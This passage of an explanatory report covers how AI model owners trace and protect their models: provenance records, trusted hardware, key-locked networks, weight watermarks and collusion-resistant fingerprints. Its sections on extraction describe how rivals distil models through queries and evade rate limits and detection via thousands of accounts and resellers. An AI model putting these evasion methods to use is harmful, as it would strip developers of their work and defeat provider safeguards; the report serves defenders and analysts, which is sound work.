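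In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a minimum set of entries for such lists. The entries most useful for tracing a model are its producer, version, hash and lineage, including any models its developer fine-tuned or distilled to make it. The list should also carry its author's signature. The entries are voluntary and add to the general ones for software that agencies from several countries set out in CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026).

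More than 300 tools support CycloneDX, according to its developers, but that figure covers software of all kinds, so it is weak evidence of how many models come with a list. A list's accuracy also depends on the honesty of whoever wrote it. In a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif objects that CycloneDX and SPDX describe a model's lineage without proving it cryptographically. The signature that the G7 group recommends would show who wrote the list and that nobody had altered it since, but not whether the list named the model's real parent.

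*Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), applies content credentials to models. These credentials are signed histories, better known for their use with photographs and videos. A signed manifest, usually in a separate file, lists the model's "ingredients". For a fine-tuned model or an adapter, these are the base model and the new training data. An adapter is a small add-on that changes a model's behaviour and only works with the model it was made for. Developers can also issue credentials for intermediate versions saved during training, which makes it easier to see where two later releases diverged.

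C2PA's guidance is less mature than OMS. It does not yet explain how to represent several models working together, and it names no publisher that issues credentials for its models. One of its examples specifies SHA-1, but researchers have produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so anyone copying the example should use SHA-256 instead. In 2026, the vine-leaf company could sensibly put a CycloneDX or SPDX list in the release and sign everything together with OMS.

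### What a ledger can add

PROV defines how to describe a model's history but not how to protect the description. In ETSI's example, someone changes the name of a dataset's creator or edits the logs of how the dataset was processed. ETSI suggests storing records on a distributed ledger, a database that many parties hold copies of and can only add entries to. It says the information then "will become immutable and can be trusted".

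An immutable ledger can establish that an entry existed by a certain date, so the company can't backdate a more convenient account once a dispute begins. This supports a claim to have made the model first, provided that the company made its entry before anyone could steal the model. But the entry itself may be false. If the company records that it had permission to use a rival's photographs when it didn't, the ledger will preserve that false statement.

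ETSI also wants only authorised people to read the records, so they can't be put in full on a public ledger. The company can keep the record private and publish only its hash. It can do this without a blockchain, by depositing the hash with a trusted third party or adding it to a public append-only log like the one in which the Kaggle prototype recorded each signing. A distributed ledger makes more sense when several companies train a model together and none of them wants another to control the record.

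### Retraining as a check

Repeating the recorded work can expose false or missing entries. Repeating quantisation can aim to produce an identical file. That goal is rarely realistic for training, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. Even when both are fixed, parallel processors may add numbers in a different order and get slightly different results.

ETSI calls training reproducible if the same setup gives the same results by a chosen criterion. The person checking first confirms that the code, settings and environment match the record and that the dataset hashes are correct. The easiest way to compare the results is then by overall measures such as accuracy. ETSI recommends at least 30 training runs to find out how much these measures vary.

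Retraining can show that the recorded method is able to produce such a model, but not that it produced this one. If the record lists 94% accuracy for the leaf classifier but 30 new runs all score between 88% and 90%, something in the record is probably missing or false. If the new runs score between 93% and 95%, the listed accuracy is plausible, but training on different photographs might have given the same accuracy.

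A stricter test compares individual answers. Two classifiers that each score 94% on 1,000 photographs make 60 mistakes each, but the mistakes may differ, so the classifiers could disagree on as many as 120 photographs. ETSI also suggests comparing how the models respond to deliberately misleading inputs and which features explain their answers. In one example, ETSI accepts training as reproducible after only two runs with equal accuracy, which is too lenient.

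Training time is a particularly unreliable basis for comparison. ETSI cites a 2020 study in which Pham and colleagues found that it could vary by up to 4,014.8% (roughly fortyfold) between runs, so a retraining run that takes much longer than the recorded one is not good evidence of a false record. Cost is another obstacle, because 30 runs may be affordable for a leaf classifier but not for a large language model.

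### When the other side does not cooperate

A thief can discard the record. The app's makers could delete the manifest, the signature and the component list, and the classifier would work as well as before. If they fine-tuned or quantised it, its weight files would no longer match the company's manifest. They could also sign the altered model themselves, and that signature would be valid.

The company's records would still help it prove when and how it developed its own classifier, which the defendants in the Chinese cases above could not do for their products. But to connect the app to the classifier, the company needs evidence from the app, either a watermark or the result of a lineage test that needs no records.

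## Preventing copying and unauthorised use

The vine-leaf company would not need evidence from the app if it could stop people copying the classifier. How it can do that depends on what customers receive. The drone manufacturer needs the weights on board because a drone over a vineyard may have no network connection. The growers' cooperative could send photographs to the company's server and get back only diagnoses.

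### Encrypting the weights

Before sending the classifier to a drone, the company can encrypt the weight file and lock the key so that only that drone can open it. Anyone who intercepts the transfer or takes the drone's memory card then can't use the file. Encrypting a file takes little computing power, so the main burden is managing the keys. If a customer replaces a broken chip, the classifier may stop working until the company issues a new key.

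An ordinary chip can only calculate with decrypted weights, so the drone's memory holds them unencrypted while the model is running. An owner can put the drone on a workbench and try to read them from memory. Encryption therefore protects the company much better against outsiders than against its own customers.

Some cryptographic methods avoid decrypting the weights. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers, and secure multi-party computation splits the numbers among several computers so that none of them has the whole. ETSI mentions both as ways to protect a model in use, but warns that they reduce performance.

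### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that keeps code and data hidden from the rest of the machine, including its operating system and its operator. Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check that the area is genuine. Suppose the insurer insists on running the classifier on its own server because its claims photographs are confidential. The company could protect the weights like this:

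1. The insurer's processor loads the classifier software into the protected area and hashes it.
2. The company sends a random number, which stops anyone reusing an old reply. The processor signs the hash and the number with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. The company checks the signature, and compares the hash with that of the software it approved.
4. If both are correct, the company sends the decryption key through an encrypted channel that ends inside the protected area.
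5. The software decrypts the weights there and runs the classifier, so the insurer sees only the diagnoses.

In 2024, ETSI called TEEs promising but noted that not all of them supported graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of a large neural network's calculations. By 2026, only particular hardware had this limitation. NVIDIA has offered a confidential-computing mode in its main data-centre GPUs since the H100. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (TS 104 033, 2026) describes protected areas on both the main processor and the accelerator (a GPU or similar chip). In this design, the accelerator measures its own environment, the main processor verifies the result, and the two can agree on a key to encrypt the data passing between them. Many small chips have no comparable feature, so the company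 would have to check what the drone's chip supports.

Encrypting memory slows processing. The best-known weakness is side channels, which are clues such as timing and patterns of memory use. Even if an observer can't read the data, the number of memory reads may reveal the size of a layer, and a series of such clues may reveal the whole architecture. Designers can add fake memory traffic to confuse the observer, but ETSI warns that this may not be enough.

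Attestation has limits too. Anyone who extracted the built-in signing key could make an unprotected machine pass the check. A valid result shows only which program is running, and that program might have a bug that leaks the weights.

### Networks that need a key

A key-locked network is accurate only for someone with the right key, so a thief who copies the weights gets a poor classifier. One way to make one, which ETSI takes from a 2020 paper by Chakraborty and colleagues, is to build the key into training. A neuron normally adds up its weighted inputs and applies a fixed function *f* to the sum. In a simple version of locking, a secret bit *k*, either 0 or 1, determines whether the sum changes sign:

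output = *f*((−1)^*k* × sum)

Training finds weights that work with these sign changes. An authorised device has the key in its chip and applies the changes correctly. Someone who guesses the key at random gets about half the signs wrong, and the errors spread from layer to layer, reducing accuracy. ETSI's report states that accuracy falls for "an authorized usage", but this must be a misprint for "unauthorized".

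The company can also lock a finished network by using a secret key to rearrange its filters, the small grids of weights that detect visual patterns. A layer with 64 filters has about 10^89 possible orders, far too many to try. But the scrambled network still contains every filter, so a thief with some labelled photographs could try retraining it. ETSI gives no measurements of how well locked networks resist retraining, and describes such methods as a "lightweight level of protection".

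Locking can also harm honest customers. Some swapping schemes keep the overall mix of answers realistic, so that a thief doesn't notice the network is locked. If a customer's key chip developed a fault, the same feature would make the wrong diagnoses look plausible.

ETSI lists two related techniques. The first changes how a network runs so that side channels give a misleading picture of its architecture. This also affects the amount of computation and the delay. ETSI's references for this technique include *NeuroUnlock*, a 2022 paper on recovering architectures disguised this way. The second technique trains a network to be extremely sensitive to changes in its weights. ETSI recommends it against extraction, but it makes more sense against someone who steals the weights and modifies them, because an extracted copy has its own weights. It would presumably also prevent an honest customer from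 fine-tuning the model.

Neither locking nor trusted hardware prevents an authorised customer from collecting the model's answers and training a copy on them.

### What TS 104 033 requires

ETSI (2026) announced TS 104 033 on 2 June 2026 as a security baseline for the computing platforms that train and run models. It contains requirements, unlike ETSI's traceability report, but several of the protections most useful to a model's owner are only recommendations.

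| Protection | Verb in TS 104 033 |
|---|---|
| Keep models and datasets confidential in transit and in storage | Shall |
| Prevent customers who share the platform from reaching each other's content | Shall |
| Process models in secure, isolated environments | Shall |
| Disable external physical interfaces, such as debugging ports, after manufacture | Shall |
| Use secure boot, which checks system software as the machine starts | Shall |
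| Allow decryption only on a platform with a designated accelerator | Should |
| Protect the connection between the main processor and the accelerator | Should |
| Check a model's integrity before running it | Should |
| Detect attacks on running models, including attempts to steal them | Should |

The specification is for data centres and edge computing, which uses computers close to where the data is collected. ETSI says designers of phones and embedded devices may adapt it, so the company can't assume it covers a phone app or a drone.

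The requirement for "secure and isolated environments" doesn't specify a TEE. The detailed design with attested areas on both chips appears only in an informative annex. A platform could therefore meet the mandatory requirements and still leave the weights readable by its operator. Before sending weights to someone else's data centre, the company should ask about attestation, accelerator memory and decryption tied to the hardware.

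The recommendation on detecting model theft is also hard to use as a test. ETSI wants detection to work with any type of model and add little overhead, but it sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false-alarm rate.

### How extraction works

Now suppose that the company keeps the classifier on its own server and a rival subscribes to the service. The rival can extract a copy by sending in unlabelled photographs of leaves, recording the answers and training another network to give the same ones. The service has then done the botanists' work of labelling the photographs. Its answers are even more useful if they include probabilities, such as 70% downy mildew, 25% powdery mildew and 5% black rot. Training adjusts the copy to minimise

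−Σ *p*ₖ log *q*ₖ

where *p*ₖ is the probability that the original gives to disease *k* and *q*ₖ is the copy's. For this photograph, the sum is smallest when the copy also answers 70%, 25% and 5%. If the service returned only "downy mildew", *p* would be 1 for that disease and 0 for the others. The rival would not learn that the leaf also looked somewhat like powdery mildew, and would generally need more photographs to make an equally good copy.

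For very simple models, exact probabilities can give away everything. ETSI cites work from 2016 by Tramèr and colleagues on stealing models through their interfaces. In logistic regression, which chooses between two answers, the probability *p* satisfies

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

The rival knows the inputs *x* and the answer *p*, so each query gives one linear equation. A model with 1,000 inputs has 1,001 unknowns, so 1,001 suitable queries are enough to solve for all of them, apart from rounding errors. Deep networks can't be solved this simply, so rivals train copies on large numbers of answers.

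The language-model answers most useful to a copyist often include the reasoning that the model writes before its final reply. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports a test of this by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. A student model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill. A student trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. Summaries are therefore less useful to a copyist, but these figures don't show how much the student still gained from them, because they don't include its score before training.

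A rival can also use the original model to grade another model's answers, then use the grades to train that other model by reinforcement learning, which makes highly graded behaviour more likely. The rival benefits even if it never trains on the original's own answers.

### The 2026 distillation campaigns

Extraction, usually called distillation, became a major public dispute in 2026. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude: more than 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers allegedly used resellers that ran networks of accounts.

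The numbers were much larger in September, when Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese developers. It gave new counts for five of them:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Main activity reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Collecting Claude's reasoning to train Qwen models |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Sending its own customers' requests to Claude and saving answers |
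| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Sending selected customers' requests to Claude and collecting reasoning |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Collecting and cleaning reasoning for training |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replaying its users' conversations through Claude |

The totals cover different periods, so comparing them can be misleading. DeepSeek's total is less than a tenth of Alibaba's, but its daily average was about half of Alibaba's if Alibaba was active throughout the three months. An exchange is also not necessarily a training example. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean material it had already collected.

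The other two developers were SenseTime and MiniMax. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic found that MiniMax had set up a reseller through a shell company and inferred that the reseller's purpose was to collect customers' exchanges.

Anthropic notes that OpenAI has also drawn attention to distillation since early 2025 and that Google published a report on it in 2026. In September, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The advisory accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. It named OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok as targets alongside Anthropic's Claude.

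### How the accusers identified the developers

In the February cases, Anthropic linked accounts through IP addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. Anthropic traced some of these accounts to individual researchers. Details in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same users on their services.

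Anthropic linked the requests in the MiniMax case to the development of a particular model. It noticed the campaign before MiniMax released that model, and found that the timing fitted MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours.

The evidence is detailed, but outsiders can't check most of it without Anthropic's logs. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the dispute, and it used the February findings to argue for chip export restrictions, which it already supported. More fundamentally, account records show who asked the questions, but proving that a released model learned from the answers takes further evidence from the model or its developer's records.

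The agencies' advisory dates DeepSeek's distillation for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the source models it lists include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. It also lists gpt-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, although OpenAI had released that model's weights for anyone to use. These entries make the list unreliable as a record of which models were distilled from which, though they don't disprove the main accusation.

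### Defences and what they cost honest users

ETSI suggests limiting the number of queries, which works best against a rival with one account. The February campaigns averaged only about 670 exchanges per account. Moonshot later spread almost 300,000 customer requests over 5,380 accounts in ten days, an average of fewer than six per account per day. A limit low enough to stop such a network would also block the growers' cooperative, which might submit thousands of photographs in a week during an outbreak of mildew.

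Account checks make it harder to create thousands of false identities. Anthropic can require identity documents when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check. These checks take some privacy from honest users and may delay their access. They also do little against resellers who use access keys stolen from legitimate customers.

Detection systems look for patterns across accounts. A single request for careful data analysis is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest extraction. According to 许, Anthropic's detector wrongly flags less than 0.1% of legitimate traffic. If that rate applies to individual requests, up to 1,000 in every million legitimate requests could be wrongly blocked. Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has charged for requests blocked by safeguards that meet the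 0.1% standard, so customers may have to pay for legitimate requests that were blocked by mistake.

Less informative answers affect honest users as well as copyists. If the leaf service stops showing probabilities, a grower can't tell a confident diagnosis from a near guess that a botanist should check. Claude now summarises its reasoning, which gives users less to inspect. Anthropic has also stopped new developer accounts from editing the earlier parts of a conversation that Claude's reasoning depends on, because copyists used these edits to expose it. Some developers had to change their software as a result.

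The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. ETSI describes a related method that changes a few answers so that a copy can be recognised later. Secretly giving worse answers is riskier for honest users than refusing to answer, because a wrongly suspected user may rely on them. The three agencies report that distillers already test answers for signs of such countermeasures.

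Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported in October that, based on early evidence, its new methods had cut the data collected by distillers by around 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that this was a reduction in the reasoning tokens extracted. It doesn't show that the collection of ordinary answers fell by as much, and Anthropic can only count the distillers it recognises.

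Distillers can also move to a less protected model. Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model, gave up when the safeguards degraded the results, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. Providers have a financial reason to tolerate distillation because distillers pay for access. According to 许, Anthropic said that turning distillers away had cost it meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens.

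### Replies and government action

None of the three developers accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. China's commerce ministry replied to the American agencies' advisory on 9 September. A ministry spokesperson called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The spokesperson also said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

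Distillation is a common and legitimate technique, as Anthropic and the American agencies acknowledge. They allege that it was used without permission, through false accounts and in breach of the terms of service. The ministry's general defence of the technique does not address those allegations.

The agencies' advisory recommended better detection, altered answers and more information sharing between companies, but imposed no penalties. By mid-October, the United States had not responded to the allegations by adding the accused developers to its Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations. The executive branch also had not issued a comprehensive policy on distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

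In November, Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) reported that distillation could weaken American limits on chip sales by letting Chinese developers draw on the capabilities of American models. But training a copy still takes computing power. Nine days later, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to computing abroad.

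## Embedding a mark in the weights

The drone manufacturer will hold the classifier's weights, so the vine-leaf company can't rule out that someone will copy them. The company can hide a mark in the weights before delivery. It needs white-box access to read the mark, and a copy extracted through queries won't contain it.

### Writing bits into a layer

*Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (Uchida, Nagai and colleagues, 2017) describes the first published method for embedding a mark in a model's weights. MPAI's February 2026 specification includes it as one of three methods, under the name Regularization Term Watermarking.

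The obvious approach would be to adjust the finished weights directly, much as one hides a mark in a photograph by adjusting its pixels. Uchida and colleagues tried this on a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. By the time every bit of the mark was correct, the network's error rate had risen from 8.04% to 10.57%. They had much better results when they wrote the mark during training. A large network has many possible sets of weights that do its job about equally well, and training can steer towards one that also spells out the owner's bits. The procedure has five steps:

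1. Choose a layer. In the main experiment, this was a convolutional layer with 64 filters of 576 weights each.
2. Average the filters position by position and write the result as one list, *w*₁ to *w*ₘ, where *m* is the number of weights in a filter (here 576). Someone could reorder the filters without changing the network's answers, as long as they rearranged the next layer to match, but the averages would stay the same.
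3. Draw a secret key, the matrix *X*. It has *T* rows, one for each bit of the mark, and *m* columns, one for each averaged weight. Each entry *X*ⱼᵢ is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
4. For each bit *j*, multiply the averaged weights by the entries in row *j*, add up the products and apply the sigmoid function *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

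   *y*ⱼ = *σ*(Σᵢ *X*ⱼᵢ*w*ᵢ)

5. Train the network to minimise *E*₀ + *λE*₁. Here *E*₀ is the ordinary training loss, *λ* sets the strength of the mark, and *E*₁ measures how far the outputs *y*ⱼ are from the owner's chosen bits *b*ⱼ, each 0 or 1:

   *E*₁ = −Σⱼ [*b*ⱼ log *y*ⱼ + (1 − *b*ⱼ) log(1 − *y*ⱼ)]

If the owner wants a 1 in position *j*, only −log *y*ⱼ remains, which shrinks to zero as *y*ⱼ approaches 1. If the owner wants a 0, only −log(1 − *y*ⱼ) remains, which shrinks as *y*ⱼ approaches 0.

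MPAI prints this formula without the minus sign. The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so a developer who minimised the printed version would push every output towards the wrong bit. MPAI's software must have used the correct version, because its tests mostly recovered the mark without errors.

A toy example with four averaged weights shows how training flips a bit. Suppose the weights are 0.2, −0.1, 0.4 and 0.3, and the key's row is 1.0, −0.5, 0.8 and −1.2. The sum is 0.2 + 0.05 + 0.32 − 0.36 = 0.21, and *σ*(0.21) is about 0.55, so the bit reads as 1. If the owner wants a 0, this bit adds −log 0.45, or about 0.80, to the loss. Training then lowers the weights whose key entries are positive and raises the others until the sum falls below zero. In a real layer, each of the 576 averaged weights has to move only slightly, because the changes add up.

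Uchida and colleagues also tried simpler keys that tied each bit to a single averaged weight or to the difference between two. With one weight per bit, many of the layer's weights grew until they formed a visible peak near 2, which could alert a thief. The random key barely changed the distribution of the weights and gave the lowest error rate, 7.97%, compared with 8.21% and 8.37% for the simpler keys. ETSI describes a further refinement, in which a second network learns to tell marked weights from unmarked ones and the owner trains the model until the second network can no longer tell them apart.

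### Reading a 64-bit mark

Suppose the company's mark has 64 bits. To look for it in the app, the company averages the filters in the corresponding layer, multiplies the averages by its key, and writes 1 for each result that is zero or more and 0 for each negative result. The bit error rate is the number of these bits that differ from the mark, divided by 64.

An unrelated model doesn't give a blank result. It gives 64 bits like any other model, and about half of them will be correct by chance. Uchida and colleagues measured a bit error rate of 0.531 on an unmarked network. If each bit has an independent one-in-two chance of matching, the probability of at least *k* matches is

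Σᵣ C(64, *r*) / 2⁶⁴, for *r* from *k* to 64

where C(64, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* bits out of 64.

| Matching bits | Bit error rate | Chance that an unrelated model does at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0 | 1 in 18 billion billion |
| 55 | 0.14 | 1 in 560 million |
| 52 | 0.19 | 1 in 4.4 million |
| 48 | 0.25 | 1 in 26,000 |
| 32 | 0.50 | 55% |

A threshold of 48 might be acceptable for checking one app that the company already has reason to suspect. But if the company searched 1,000 unrelated apps with that threshold, it would have about a 4% chance of at least one false positive, so 52 would be safer.

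These figures depend on the independence assumption, which is sound if the company drew its key at random without regard to the suspect model. For any fixed set of weights, a random normal key makes each sum equally likely to be positive or negative, whatever the other sums are. The assumption fails if someone chooses the key after seeing the weights, as a forger would. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (Yao, Song and Jin, 2025) restricts the forger's choice by computing the mark's bits as a hash of the key, so that nobody can choose the key and the bits separately.

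MPAI also allows keys of 0s and 1s. Each sum then includes about half of the averaged weights, so if those weights tend to be positive, most of the bits will read as 1. In a list of 576 weights, a mean of only a tenth of their standard deviation would turn about 99% of the bits into 1s. An unrelated model could then match nearly all of a mark consisting only of 1s. Uchida and colleagues used such a mark in their experiments, but it was safe because their key was drawn from a normal distribution. The company can avoid the problem by choosing the mark's bits at random as well.

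A mark also helps to distinguish copying from a common ancestor, because an honest competitor's model shouldn't contain the company's mark even if both models started from the same public network.

### What the mark costs

The strength *λ* has to be high enough for training to get the bits right, but not so high that it interferes with the network's real task. MPAI tested four strengths on VGG16 and ResNet8, two image classifiers:

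| Strength *λ* | VGG16: change in classification error | VGG16: bit error rate | ResNet8: change in classification error | ResNet8: bit error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5% | 0.14 | 7% | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 2% | 0 | 5% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 0 | 6% | 0 |
| 1 | 11% | 0 | 7% | 0 |

MPAI's text states that the bit error rate was 0 for all configurations, but its results show errors at the weakest setting. On a 64-bit mark, error rates of 0.14 and 0.25 would leave about 55 and 48 bits correct. Either would still be evidence that the mark is present, but a customer number with a quarter of its bits wrong would be useless without strong error correction. A strength of 0.01, which Uchida and colleagues also used, seems a sensible starting point.

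The changes in classification error are relative, and MPAI's formula gives their size but not their direction. If an unmarked network misclassified 10% of photographs, a 5% change would mean that the marked network misclassified either 10.5% or 9.5%. The changes for ResNet8 don't rise steadily with strength, so some of them may only be normal variation between training runs.

Yao and colleagues got more reassuring results when they used Uchida's method on two networks and five image datasets. They read every mark without error. The marked network's accuracy was always within 0.7 percentage points of the unmarked one's, and was slightly higher in six of the ten comparisons.

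The main drawback is the extra computing time. MPAI found that the method increased training time by 16.67% on average, so a three-day run would take about 12 hours longer. The mark appeared after about 500 batches of training examples, so the company might save time by adding it only in a later stage of training. Uchida and colleagues showed that this could work by embedding a mark while fine-tuning an already trained network. Its error rate was 7.70%, compared with 7.66% after the same fine-tuning without a mark.

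A network can be marked without the original labels by training it on its own earlier predictions. A company that sells models on behalf of others could therefore mark a model without receiving its owner's labels.

A mark should have fewer bits than there are averaged weights in the layer, because each bit puts a condition on those weights. When Uchida and colleagues put 2,048 bits into a layer with 1,152 averaged weights, the network's error rate rose to 8.93%. A 64-bit mark is well below the limit for most layers.

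### Marking secretly selected weights

MPAI's specification includes a simpler method called No-Constraint Traceability. The model's owner picks some of the network's weights at random and keeps their positions as a key. The owner replaces those weights with marked values and lets training continue. To check a suspect model, the owner reads the values in the same positions and calculates how strongly they correlate with the stored ones. The method needs no extra loss term, and inserting the mark takes almost no computing power.

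The number of weights marked and the time of insertion both matter. MPAI marked 16,144 weights in ResNet8 at four different points in training. Marking them at the start changed the classification error by only 1%, but marking them at the 90th pass through the training data nearly tripled it, presumably because too little training was left to repair the damage. However, training gradually changes the marked values. In the tests with 512 marked weights in ResNet8, the correlation was only about 0.7 for a mark inserted at the start and 0.999 for one inserted at the 90th pass, though both are easily high enough for the mark to be recognised.

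MPAI counts the mark as found if the correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level. This is far too lenient for an accusation, because about one unrelated model in 20 would pass. The company could use a much stricter threshold. With 512 weights, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.044, so a threshold of 0.3 would practically rule out false positives and still detect the marks in MPAI's tests.

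MPAI also uses the same key to take a fingerprint, by recording the values already in the selected positions instead of replacing them. However, an honest competitor's model might match that fingerprint if it and the company's model were derived from the same earlier model.

Sangeeth, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting Deep Neural Network Intellectual Property with Chaos-Based White-Box Watermarking*, add small numbers to a layer's weights instead of replacing some of them. A short formula generates the numbers, starting from a secret value:

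*x*ₙ₊₁ = *rx*ₙ(1 − *x*ₙ)

For suitable values of *r*, a tiny change in the starting value soon produces a completely different sequence. The owner can therefore store *r*, the starting value and the strength instead of a large key. A short round of fine-tuning after marking repairs any loss of accuracy. The check uses differences between weights, so the owner would also need to keep an unmarked copy. The tests covered only small image classifiers.

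### Passport layers

An ordinary mark has no effect on how well the network works, so a thief can ignore it. Fan, Ng and Chan (2019), in *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, made the network's accuracy depend on the proof of ownership. Many networks multiply the output of each filter by a scale factor *γ* and add a shift *β*. Normally, training sets these two numbers and the model's file stores them. In a passport layer, the network calculates them from the layer's weights *W* and two secret arrays, *P*₁ and *P*₂, which together form the passport:

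*γ* = average(*W* ∗ *P*₁) and *β* = average(*W* ∗ *P*₂)

The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, the operation that a filter performs on an image. A wrong passport produces wrong scale factors and shifts. In a test with ten classes, this reduced accuracy to about 10%, no better than guessing.

The passport can also carry a payload. During training, an extra loss term pushes each scale factor to be positive or negative, as the owner chooses. A layer with 64 filters then stores 64 bits in the signs of its scale factors.

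Fan and colleagues proposed three ways to use passports:

- **Give the passport to customers.** The network then only works for people who have it, but each answer takes about 10% more computation and customers have to keep the passport secret.
- **Keep the passport private.** The owner trains the network to work both with ordinary scale factors and with the passport. Customers receive the ordinary version, and the owner adds the passport layers only to prove ownership.
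- **Combine a private passport with a trigger set.** The owner can first test a suspect model through its public interface, then use the passport once a court grants access to the weights.

A private passport would suit the vine-leaf company better, since it places no burden on customers and they can't leak it. However, attackers can forge a working passport. *Steganographic Passport* (2024) reports that a newer attack defeated this design on every combination of network and dataset in its tests.

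### A different mark for each customer

To find out whose copy leaked, the company can fine-tune a separate copy of the classifier for each customer, with the customer's number in the payload. It then needs a stricter threshold for a match. If it compared an unrelated app with the marks of 300 customers and accepted 48 matching bits out of 64, it would have about a 1% chance of wrongly accusing a customer.

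Customers can also work together, as when the drone manufacturer and the insurer average their two copies, weight by weight. The averaged classifier should still work, because the copies are nearly identical apart from their marks. Any bit that the two marks share survives, but a bit that differs becomes unreliable because one copy pushes the sum up and the other pushes it down. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) calls this a "zero-cost threat" because it takes no retraining and doesn't reduce the quality of the output. *BlackCATT* (2026), which studied marks in a model's responses, found that averaging just two copies damaged the marks more than any other change it compared.

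*DeepMarks* (Chen, Darvish Rohani and Koushanfar, 2018) presents watermarks, called "fingerprints", that can still identify customers who do this. The paper considers giving each customer an entirely separate signal. That works well for a single leak, but if ten customers average their copies, each signal has only a tenth of its original strength. Separate signals also limit the number of customers to the length of the mark.

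Their better solution is a code in which the customers' marks overlap in a planned way. One version has seven bits and serves seven customers. Three of its codes are enough to show how it works:

| Customer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Drone manufacturer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Insurer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

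The company embeds each 1 as +1 and each 0 as −1. If the drone manufacturer and the insurer average their copies, the company reads 1, 1, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0. It counts only values above 0.85 as 1s, which gives 1100000. The first two positions are the only ones where both customers have a 1, and no other pair of customers shares 1s in exactly those positions, so the company can identify both.

If the cooperative joined in, the result would be 1000000, which other groups of three could also produce. The seven-bit code can therefore identify at most two colluders. A longer code for 31 customers can identify up to five. Chen and colleagues tested it on two small image classifiers, with 10,000 randomly chosen groups for each group size. They identified every colluder in groups of up to five without accusing anyone innocent. As groups grew larger, the detection rate eventually fell to about 19%, and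 some innocent customers came under suspicion.

Before it issues any copies, the company should therefore decide how many colluders it wants to withstand. With only three customers, a short code is enough. A company that sells thousands of copies can't rule out a larger group than it planned for, so it should treat the result as a reason to investigate, not as proof of who leaked the model.

### Marks for language models

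Fine-tuning a separate copy for every customer is affordable for a leaf classifier but expensive for a language model with billions of weights. In *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) insert marks without training. Their method changes the embedding layer, a table with a row of numbers for each word fragment the model can read.

The method first calculates a matrix *A* from the part of the model that relates words to one another. This matrix stays the same when someone rearranges the model's internals without changing its answers. The method then selects 50 places in the embedding table, uses a secret key to shuffle the numbers there, and solves a set of linear equations to find small changes that make the product of *A* and the shuffled numbers zero. In a copied model, the product should still be close to zero with the right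 key, but it should look random with a wrong key.

To check a copy, the test compares the customer's key with random keys at 50 places. A place counts as a match if the customer's key ranks in the top 20%, and the key passes if at least 30 places match. A wrong key would pass about seven times in ten billion, so with 100,000 customers, the chance that at least one wrong key passes is about 0.007%. Like the 64-bit figures, this assumes that the matches are independent.

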